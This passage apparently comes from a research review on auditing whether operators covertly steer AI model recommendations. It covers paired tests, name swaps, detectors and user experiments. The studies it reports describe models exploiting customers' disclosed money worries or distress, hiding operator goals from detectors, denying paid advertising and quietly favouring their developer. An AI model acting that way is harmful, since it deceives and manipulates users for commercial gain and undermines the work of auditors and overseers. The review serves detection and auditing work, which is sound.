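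Choosing the sponsor at random keeps the assistant's existing preferences out of the result. Suppose an assistant recommends airline A 60% of the time and airline B 40% when neither pays a commission, and a commission adds 10 percentage points for whichever airline pays it. A tester who always makes A the payer sees the assistant recommend A 70% of the time, compares that with an even split, and wrongly reports an effect of 20 points. If the tester instead makes each airline the payer in a random half of the runs, the assistant recommends the payer 70% of the time when it is A and 50% when it is B, for an average of 60%. If commissions had no effect, the average would be 50%, because the assistant always recommends one of the two, so the tester correctly measures an effect of 10 points.

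Wu's group drew its sponsors at random so that a general preference for Emirates, say, couldn't explain the results. But randomising the sponsor also cancels out a preference that came from training. If A belongs to the operator, and the developer trained the model on sales that favoured A, then the extra 10 percentage points that A gets without a commission may be what an auditor should worry about.

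A tester can look for a preference for the operator by keeping the facts of a scenario the same and swapping the company names. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models judged short scenarios, such as one about a job candidate who praises one company's model and criticises another's, and then judged the same scenarios with the companies reversed. The study compared each model's own company with two rivals, which helps to distinguish favouring that company from disliking a particular competitor.

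Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, used name swaps to test whether newer models favour their developer without saying so. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. The answer shouldn't depend on which company the user has in mind, because the bubble is the same. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

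In another test, coding agents graded a file of written answers. One model had produced all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from an old Claude model than to answers labelled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse in one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

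Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results. They developed most of the tests on Claude models first, which probably makes Claude look worse than its rivals. Many of the biases were small. A model that shows no bias may be scrupulously honest, or it may have no preference between the companies. Nobody has shown that the developers intended these biases, and a model may come to favour its maker in other ways. Even an unintended bias favours the operator when the developer is also the operator. Paired tests of instructions would miss this bias because it is present in both versions.

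Name swaps are less reliable for products such as flights. An airline's name carries information about its service and its record of cancellations, so an assistant that treats two flights with identical timetables differently isn't necessarily biased. The test works best when the name should be irrelevant to the answer, as with the bubble.

### When nobody outside can change the instructions

All the tests above required control over what the model reads. An outside auditor of ChatGPT or Muse can change the user's request but can't turn a commission off. Many researchers test models through the API, the connection that programmers use, which lets them write their own instructions. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) argues that the API is the wrong place to test product recommendations, because consumers don't normally ask for them there. Its audit used 117 real questions from shoppers to compare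 the ChatGPT and Gemini consumer products with the corresponding APIs and Google's AI Overviews. If the API and the consumer product give different answers, a test that finds no favouritism through the API doesn't show that the product is free of it.

An auditor can still compare one operator's assistant with another's. If Muse recommends products from Meta's catalogue more often than ChatGPT does, that is a reason to look closer. But the difference proves little, because the two assistants have different models, search systems and available shops as well as different funders.

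Comparing recommendations before and after a change in the operator's income gives better evidence. Suppose a hotel chain signs a commission agreement with the operator in March. An auditor who has been asking the same 200 questions every week finds that the chain's share of recommendations rose from 20% to 29%, while the share for similar chains without an agreement rose from 20% to 22%. General changes to the assistant don't explain the difference of 7 percentage points between the two rises. The chain may also have cut its prices when it signed, so the auditor has to record prices too. The auditor also needs to have started before March and to know about the agreement, which operators rarely announce.

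The operator can test its own assistant by removing the commission information, or assigning the commission to a rival, and checking whether the answers change. If the operator's interest came in through training, the closest equivalent is to train a second copy of the model without the sales data. Only the developer can do that, and it costs far more than generating a few thousand extra replies.

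## Can steering be recognised from the conversation alone?

Some third parties may be able to read what an operator's assistant wrote, even though they can't see or change the operator's instructions. A platform that hosts many companies' assistants can read their conversations, a browser extension can read its own user's, and a consumer agency receives transcripts along with complaints.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who mentions that money is extremely tight and can take either a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. A model with no goal in its instructions recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

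An auditor who reads only that reply has to judge separately whether it pushes an option, whether the push exploits something the customer disclosed, and whether it comes from a goal the operator set. An assistant can argue for a voucher on its merits without appealing to the customer's finances, and models sometimes push an option that nobody told them to push. Covert steering doesn't require exploitation either, since an assistant that quietly ranks hotels by commission uses nothing the user confided.

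### Setting the goal against the model's own advice

To train and test a detector, researchers need replies for which they already know the answers. Jiang and colleagues produced them with a method they call Goal-Anchored Probing:

1. Write everyday decisions with two options each. There were 540, spread evenly over 12 domains such as health, insurance and travel.
2. Ask the model 20 times, with no goal, which option it recommends. Keep the decision for that model only if at least 12 answers clearly choose one option and at least 80% of those agree. Of 8,100 combinations of model and decision, 7,745 passed.
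3. Make the other option the operator's goal. It might be a costlier product, or it might skip a precaution such as having a used car inspected.
4. Write customer messages in matched pairs that differ by one sentence. One customer writes "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and the other writes that money is not an issue. Other pairs concern anxiety, knowledge of the subject, and having someone to talk to.
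5. Collect two replies to every message under each of five sets of instructions. One has no goal. The others state the goal plainly, present it as approved company policy, add points for success, or tell the assistant to conceal it.

That makes 80 replies for each decision and model, or 619,600 from the 15 models. Two language models then labelled every reply for whether it pushed the goal and whether any sentence used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept it. Sympathy alone didn't count. On the sampled replies where two human annotators agreed, the models' joint label matched theirs 96% of the time.

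The matched messages make it possible to measure targeting, which means exploiting vulnerable customers more than others:

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

Each $e$ is the share of replies that exploit what the customer said. The first bracket is the increase the goal causes among customers who say, for instance, that money is tight, and the second is the increase among those who say it isn't. We subtract the second because a model can exploit those customers' words too ("since cost isn't a concern, take the premium plan"). If the goal raises the rate from 2% to 25% in the first group and from 3% to 16% in the second, $\tau$ is 23 minus 13, or 10 percentage points. The other 13 points of the first group's increase reflect a habit of turning whatever the customer says into a sales argument.

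### Which assistants used the customer's troubles

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 did so using distress or money worries that users had disclosed. The table shows how often some of the models pushed the goal.

| Model | No goal | Goal stated plainly | Goal to be concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine downloadable models, pooled | 13.9% | 54.1% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.2% | 66.9% | 28.2% |
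| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0% | 31.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.1% | 91.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.9% | 88.0% | 49.4% |

In the downloadable models, a plainly stated goal produced a targeting effect of 10.4 points for money worries (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 12.4) and 6.7 points for distress (5.2 to 8.2). Rewarding success with points raised these effects to 15.8 and 11.6. Whether customers had anybody to talk to made no difference. Those who said they understood the subject were exploited slightly more than those who said they didn't, perhaps because praising customers' knowledge can also help sell to them.

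The tactics were fairly predictable. Models usually promised relief to customers who were distressed, and described the cost as a saving or an investment to those worried about money. In one scenario, the goal was to get a customer with a head injury to stay home instead of going to the emergency room. Gemini 3.6 Flash told the anxious customer that "since you're feeling so overwhelmed", the best thing was to sleep it off.

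The GPT models changed a great deal between generations. GPT-4.1-mini behaved much like the downloadable models. GPT-5.4-mini still pushed the goal in almost a third of replies, but its targeting effect for money worries was −6.7 points, meaning the goal raised exploitation less for customers who were short of money than for others. It advised one of them not to pay the $120 seat fee it had been told to sell. GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the goal. These models may also differ in size, so age may not fully explain the change. Newer models aren't always safer. The newest Gemini model tested had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for money worries.

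### What a trained detector can see

Finding a push is the easiest of the three tasks, at least when someone has added an advertisement to a finished answer. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on answers from AI search engines, some with advertisements inserted by a language model. They then changed the style of the advertisements and the models that wrote them. The best detector still found about 99% of the hardest ones. The detection rate of a much lighter program, which could run easily on a user's own device, fell from 91% to 43%.

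Telling exploitation from ordinary salesmanship is harder. Jiang and colleagues trained small language models on replies from the nine downloadable models with plainly stated goals, then tested them on decisions they had not seen. Half the test replies were exploitative pushes and half were other pushes, so guessing would score 50%. The best of these trained models scored 79% when it read only the reply and 83% when it also read the customer's message. Model judges not trained for this task did much worse. Three small ones scored 52% to 53%, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about 62%.

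Part of that gap comes from the information each judge was given. The two models that supplied the labels had no special training either, but they were told which option was the goal and examined the reply sentence by sentence. The trained detectors also had an advantage, because they learned from the same labellers whose verdicts counted as correct. So the result shows only that asking a general-purpose model works poorly when it isn't told the goal, not that such a model can't recognise exploitation.

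Whether a reply is exploitative sometimes depends heavily on the customer's message. The researchers took replies that pushed the customer and swapped the customer's disclosure for its opposite, and this often changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. On those pairs, a detector that read only the reply did no better than chance, while one that read both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time. This is a serious problem for auditing an assistant with stored memory, because the user may have made the disclosure months earlier, in a conversation the auditor doesn't have.

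Detectors also missed more exploitation when customers were vulnerable. Among customers of the downloadable models, the detector missed 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at people who were short of money, compared with 10% for everyone else. This may be because manipulative sentences can share most of their words with comforting ones.

Detection performance dropped more with unfamiliar vulnerabilities than with unfamiliar models, and real users have many more kinds of vulnerability than the four tested. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so chance is 50%. Training on three kinds of disclosure and testing on the fourth gave an AUROC of 73%, compared with 84% when a training set of the same size covered all four.

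In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found that existing manipulation scores did not track how far people's beliefs moved, so even a perfect detector of manipulative wording wouldn't measure its effect.

### When the operator hides its goal

The question about the operator's goal matters most for holding a company responsible. The downloadable models pushed the less suitable option in 14% of replies even when they had no goal, so a push alone does not prove that the operator set one. To test attribution, Jiang and colleagues had detectors separate pushes made under a goal from pushes made without one. The table compares the detectors' AUROC on this task with their AUROC on detecting exploitation, when trained only on plainly stated goals.

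| Test replies | Does the push exploit a disclosure? | Does it come from an operator's goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar models, goal stated plainly | 88.6% | 94.9% |
| Unfamiliar models, goal stated plainly | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Familiar models, goal concealed | 89.4% | 61.2% |
| Unfamiliar models, goal concealed | 90.1% | 53.3% |

When the goals were concealed, the exploitation was still visible, but almost no evidence remained of who was behind it. Human annotators did little better. The two annotators were right on 56% and 66% of 50 pushes written under concealed goals.

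Broader training recovered much of the loss. When the same amount of training data covered a mix of all four kinds of goal, attribution on concealed replies from unfamiliar models rose from 53.3% to 84.3%. The mix had to include some form of concealment. On the downloadable models, a mix without any reached only 59.5%, while training on other styles of concealment reached 81.7% on a style the detector hadn't seen. An auditor can therefore prepare for concealment in general, but an operator that finds a sufficiently different style can still make its goal harder to identify. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could make operators register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

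These replies are all single answers to two-option questions in English, with invented customers. The method also sets every goal against the model's own recommendation, so it can't show what happens when the operator wants what the model would have advised anyway, or when the model has no preference and the goal decides the answer.

### When nobody says what to look for

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, studied the detection of a wider range of behaviour, which they call hidden intentions. They defined ten categories, including commercial and emotional manipulation, and set up two small models to show each kind of behaviour only on certain topics. One version promoted Mercedes whenever the user asked about cars. Half of the 4,000 test prompts triggered the behaviour. They made the manipulation obvious to give detectors a good chance.

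Classifiers trained on one topic often failed on another because they had learned the topic rather than the behaviour. Jiang's detectors probably carried over better because their training covered hundreds of decisions. Srivastav and colleagues then tried language models as judges. When GPT-4.1 was told which category to look for, it missed 12% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of clean replies. When it was asked only whether the reply contained any manipulation, which is more realistic for an auditor, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. On the same question, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of cases, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% but wrongly flagged 66% of clean replies.

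### Why most alarms are false when steering is rare

About half the replies in these tests were manipulative, a share that would be very unusual in ordinary use. Suppose instead that 1% are manipulative, and an auditor checks 10,000 replies with a detector that catches 80% of manipulative replies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80% of clean ones (its specificity). The detector would catch 80 of the 100 manipulative replies, but it would also flag 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 80 of its 2,060 flags, or about 4%, would be correct.

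In general, if $\pi$ is the share of replies that are exploitative, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity), then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Applying this formula to the judges' average error rates in *Unknown Unknowns*, without a named category, gives the following.

| Judge | Cases missed | False-alarm rate | Alarms right if half of replies are manipulative | Alarms right if 1% are |
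|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 81% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 88% | 7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 94% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 60% | 1.5% |

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't solve the problem, partly because GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower overall than GPT-4.1. But half the cases in their test were positive. When positive cases are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more, and GPT-5.4 had the lower rate. Two OpenAI models are also too few to establish a trend, and stronger judges now exist. Still, if 1% of replies are exploitative, any judge with 80% sensitivity needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% or lower for at least half its alarms to be right.

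Jiang's detectors have the same problem. In a set where 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes, the best detector found 67% of them, and 65% of its alarms were right. If its error rates stayed the same but only 1% of replies were exploitative, only about 16% of its alarms would be right. Such a detector can still help choose which replies a person should read, but one flagged reply isn't enough to justify an accusation.

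Nobody knows how common operator steering is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for a different problem and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Steering could be rarer than that across all assistants but very common at one company, because a company's instruction applies to every conversation its assistant has.

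### Pooling one operator's conversations

This is why it helps to judge an operator across many replies instead of judging each reply alone. If an operator's instruction makes 30% of an assistant's replies exploitative, the 80/80 detector will flag 38% of all its replies, compared with 20% for a clean assistant. With 500 replies, chance moves the observed rate by only about 4 points either way, so the operator can be detected even though many individual flags are wrong.

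When exploitation is rare, pooling is much less forgiving. At 1%, the detector flags 20.6% of replies. The auditor can work back from the alarm rate $p$ with a standard correction:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

If the false-alarm rate is 20%, the estimated share of exploitative replies is 0.6/60, or 1%. If the rate is 19%, the same alarms imply a share of 2.6%. If it is 21%, the estimate falls below zero and the operator looks innocent. A one-point error in the false-alarm rate therefore shifts the estimate by more than the 1% the auditor is trying to detect.

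More conversations don't fix this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate, which in the same symbols is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of pooled replies, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of clean and exploitative replies that people have labelled to measure the detector's errors. The first term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but the other two don't. When exploitation is rare, the third term is tiny because $\pi^2$ is tiny, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimated false-alarm rate. With 1,000 labelled clean replies, the 80/80 detector can't estimate the exploitative share to better than about 4 points either way, even from a billion conversations. Getting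 within half a point would take about 67,000 labelled clean replies. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would need about 2,400.

The labelled replies also have to resemble the ones under audit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient sample can make the correction wrong, and recommends measuring them on a random sample of the same traffic. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured false alarms on pages from the population it was studying, and found a rate above the 1% its detectors had been set to allow on benchmark text. A debt adviser's customers mention money worries far more often than a shoe shop's, so the detector may raise more false alarms about the debt adviser's assistant. One company's stock phrase can also set off the same false alarm thousands of times.

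A low alarm rate isn't reassuring if the detector misses most cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judging customers' conversations with transaction agents reported no defects in one set, but it generally caught only about a fifth of the known types, so finding none put no useful limit on the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable as $s$ approaches $f$. Attributing concealed goals comes close to this situation. A detector with an AUROC of 53% barely separates the two groups, so pooling its verdicts would require knowing its errors almost perfectly.

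Pooling works better if the auditor can also question the assistant and compare its answers with earlier ones. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked models the same few open questions repeatedly, before and after adding a religious or political slant to the hidden instructions. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the averages of the two batches. They then shuffled answers between the batches to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In 95% to 100% of cases, the test correctly identified whether the instructions had changed, even when the slanted instructions told the model not to mention its beliefs.

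Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* how quickly weak evidence can add up. Their method tests whether a suspect assistant runs on a copy of known instructions. When it did, a single question detected the copy about 79% of the time. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 questions would detect it more than 99.9% of the time. That figure does not measure how often the vote would wrongly flag an assistant that runs on different instructions.

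Both methods need a reference, such as answers collected before the operator adopted its goal. If the operator had the goal from the first day, the comparison shows no change. If the answers change, the cause may be a commission or a new rule about politeness, and the auditor still has to read them to find out which.

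## Do people notice steering, and do they follow it?

Paired tests and detectors examine what an assistant writes. To find out whether people notice steering and follow the steered advice, researchers have to study people using an assistant that is set up to sell something.

### Choosing an e-book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each could choose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced from $2.99 to $10. The software randomly designated one in five books as "sponsored", so sponsored books suited readers no better than the rest, and people would choose one about 20% of the time without promotion.

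The shop had five versions. One was an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. In the other four, people chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The mildest chat version showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the remaining three, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to take sponsored books. In one of these, they also warned participants and put a "Sponsored" label on the books. In another, they told the model to hide what it was doing.

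After shopping, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, toward which books. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
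| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| Chat, model persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
| Chat, model persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

Instructing the models to persuade people increased sales of sponsored books, while moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself. The five models were about equally persuasive. When they hid the persuasion, they sold about a third fewer sponsored books, but people were roughly half as likely to notice it. Mild dark patterns offer operators a similar tradeoff between effectiveness and detection.

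The models rarely invented facts about the books. They praised the sponsored ones at length, tied them to the reader's stated tastes, and gave the others caveats or a single flat sentence. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model disparaged the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics and may have used different ones with hesitant readers.

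People in all the chat versions rated the experience higher than people who used the search page. But they were no more confident that the book suited them, and no more likely to expect to read it.

Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. They then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. In the persuasion versions, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, a drop of roughly one-seventh.

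The paper cites the high share of participants who kept their chosen book as evidence of genuine conviction. That may be right, but participants were comparing the book with a dollar, not with the book they would have picked without the sales talk. Someone the model had steered from one good novel to another would probably keep the second rather than take the dollar. Offering to swap the chosen book for an unsponsored one would have been a more direct test.

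### Advisers with something worse to sell

Because Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, following the model's advice did readers little harm on average. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advice that was bad for the person. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some were purchases. For a fitness tracker, the harmful options were a likely scam, a tracker over the shopper's budget, and a cheap one with costly subscription fees. Others were emotional, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend.

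Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the model tried to help. Another had hidden instructions under which it earned 100 points for moving the person to a particular harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| Adviser | Switched to a harmful option, purchases | Switched to a harmful option, emotional decisions |
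|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher neutral rate for purchases, 35.8%, which would make the effect somewhat smaller but still large. By either figure, many people moved to a bad option even when there was no hidden goal.

The tactics did not increase the rate of harmful switches, but they may have made the steering easier to notice. In the purchase decisions, 29% of participants who had the adviser with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only a hidden goal. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so this comparison is unreliable. Most people in each group found their adviser helpful. For purchases, the shares were 97.5% for the neutral adviser, 86.8% for the one with a hidden goal and 78.9% for the one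 with tactics.

Participants weren't spending their own money, and people may be more careful with a real purchase. The model also had each participant's personality scores from a questionnaire.

### Nine studies in three countries

The largest of these projects comes from Google. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the United States, the United Kingdom or India).

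Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate their support for a policy, divide imaginary savings between a steady fund and a risky one, or show their preference between two invented food supplements. A third of them then turned over cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to a model with a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone or invent information.

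Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it. For example, they could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. They could also give up part of a bonus to donate to a campaign, invest in their chosen funds or try the supplement. These offers were fictitious, but participants believed they were real.

The percentages below come from the paper's counts, pooled across countries. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

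| Subject and outcome | One-sided cards | Model with hidden goal | Model with hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had the strongest effect in finance, where it changed both people's beliefs and what they did with their bonus. In public policy, it changed beliefs and increased petition signatures, but the rise in donations was too small to rule out chance. In health, only the version with tactics changed beliefs clearly more than the cards did, and neither version significantly changed what people did.

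The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which can make an effect look larger than it is. In finance, the odds ratio for changing sides with the manipulative version was 3.44, which compares odds of 65 to 35 with odds of 35 to 65. The share of people who changed sides was a little under twice as high with the manipulative version.

The cards also argued for one side, so the study measures how much a conversation adds to one-sided written material, not how much biased advice moves people compared with balanced advice. The choice of cards also matters when comparing topics. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which may be part of why the model seemed weak on health. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on that topic.

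Results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two countries. In health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to act or commit money, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A test on British users alone would therefore be a poor guide to how the same assistant affects users in India.

### Manipulative wording is a poor guide to influence

Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. The model used them in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes, though the version told to use the tactics did better on some measures of belief in finance and health. Manipulating more often therefore did not reliably make the model more effective.

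People changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned a group of people. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, because the model may have used it when a person was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the language model that identified the tactics was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

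The PUPPET study by Shen and colleagues compared the wording of each conversation with its influence on the participant. 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Across six conditions, the model had a harmful hidden goal, a benevolent one or none, with or without the participant's profile. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 a statement connected to the goal, such as the claim that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices.

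Ratings rose by 3.3 points on average, but the standard deviation was about 22. The typical person's rating hardly changed, while some people's ratings rose or fell a lot.

Shen and colleagues then scored every conversation using prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation or persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief change.

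The researchers asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation, and the models did better. The changes they predicted had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes, so the best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14 points on average. It underestimated how much people's ratings changed, while Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash overestimated it. Giving the models the participant's profile hardly improved their predictions.

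The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors because it includes conversations in which the model had no hidden goal and counts changes of mind in any direction. It therefore treats people who were convinced by good advice the same as people the model misled, although a manipulation detector should react only to the second group. Even so, an auditor who wants to know how much an assistant changed people's minds has to measure their views directly, because the transcript alone gives a rough estimate at best.

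### Advertisements woven into the reply

For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred a user's interests from the conversation and worked a suitable product into its replies. They told 179 people that the study was about the chatbot's personality, then had them use it to write stories, plan meals and draft cover letters. Some participants saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained one.

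Between 67% and 88% of the people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were advertisements. Several assumed the chatbot had named a company because the company was popular and trustworthy, and some mistook the product links for sources. People rated the GPT-4o chatbot with hidden advertisements as more helpful and credible than the one without. In one case, the chatbot wrote praise for the design service Canva into a teacher's cover letter.

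About half of the people who had the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only three or four clicked on it. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising. One participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and the chatbot denied it. An honest answer from the assistant may be more useful than a link. However, each group had only about 30 people, and the study did not measure whether anyone bought anything.

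### Does disclosure help?

Disclosure, the obvious remedy, made little difference in the e-book experiment, where labels reduced the share of sponsored choices only from 61.2% to 55.5%. That difference could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be larger, as a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, one in January and the other in February, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single randomised study.

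Research on human advisers had already given reasons for doubt. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to estimate the value of jars of coins. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, participants received advice from people who had a better look at the jars, and advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the participants guessed too high. When the conflict was disclosed, advisers exaggerated more, and participants discounted the advice less than they should have. The same researchers examined the exaggeration further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Some advisers inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it, and some feel that a warning gives them moral permission to do so.

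The e-book experiment reproduced only half of this pattern. Participants did seem to discount too little, but the models showed no sign of extra exaggeration. They used nearly the same tactics with labels as without them. The main change was that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found that disclosure can make people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because they feel obliged to help the adviser. People would probably feel less obliged to a program, but the chatbot experiments did not test that.

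Later studies of human advisers differ on how serious these problems are. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms limited the damage, but argue that disclosure tends to work in the laboratory when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Users of an assistant rarely have that clarity. They can learn from a "Sponsored" label that a hotel pays, but not whether the payment changed the ranking. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports an experiment in which concern for reputation curbed biased advice and adding disclosure brought the bias back, which matters for any adviser people return to.

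The best evidence for warnings comes from politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people as well which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

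The two sets of results may be closer than they look. In the e-book experiment, persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 points over neutral descriptions, and the labels removed about 6 of those points, or a sixth. The interval allows for a reduction of slightly more than a third. The difference in subject matter may explain part of the remaining gap. The political model usually argued against what people already believed, so a warning gave them a reason to keep their view. Someone looking for a novel or asking an assistant for a hotel has no position to defend.

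The political effects were also modest in absolute terms. Without a warning, attitudes moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced that shift by about 2 points on average. The 48% figure comes from a separate calculation that averages percentage reductions across topics. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether such warnings also make people resist accurate advice, which could be a real drawback for an assistant that is usually right.

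*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) lists earlier studies in which people were still influenced after seeing a label for AI authorship, a notice about personalisation or a warning about a biased writing assistant. These studies don't necessarily contradict the political result, because such messages could halve the influence without removing it. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* changed their rankings even when they recognised that the AI was tailoring its argument to them.

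### What users' own reports can show

Operators already collect satisfaction ratings, but these experiments suggest that such ratings are weak evidence of whether an assistant is steering its users. Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. In finance, the average answer was 3.8 out of 5, although the model's instructions gave it a different priority. Satisfaction reflects whether the conversation was pleasant and useful, and steered advice can be both, so a high score for one version of an assistant doesn't rule out steering. A lower score for a commission-earning version than for a neutral version of the same assistant would be worth investigating, as the lower scores for Sabour's manipulative advisers suggest.

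Asking people whether the assistant influenced them is unreliable because they can't know what they would have chosen without it. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that people did not accurately perceive a chatbot's influence on their opinions.

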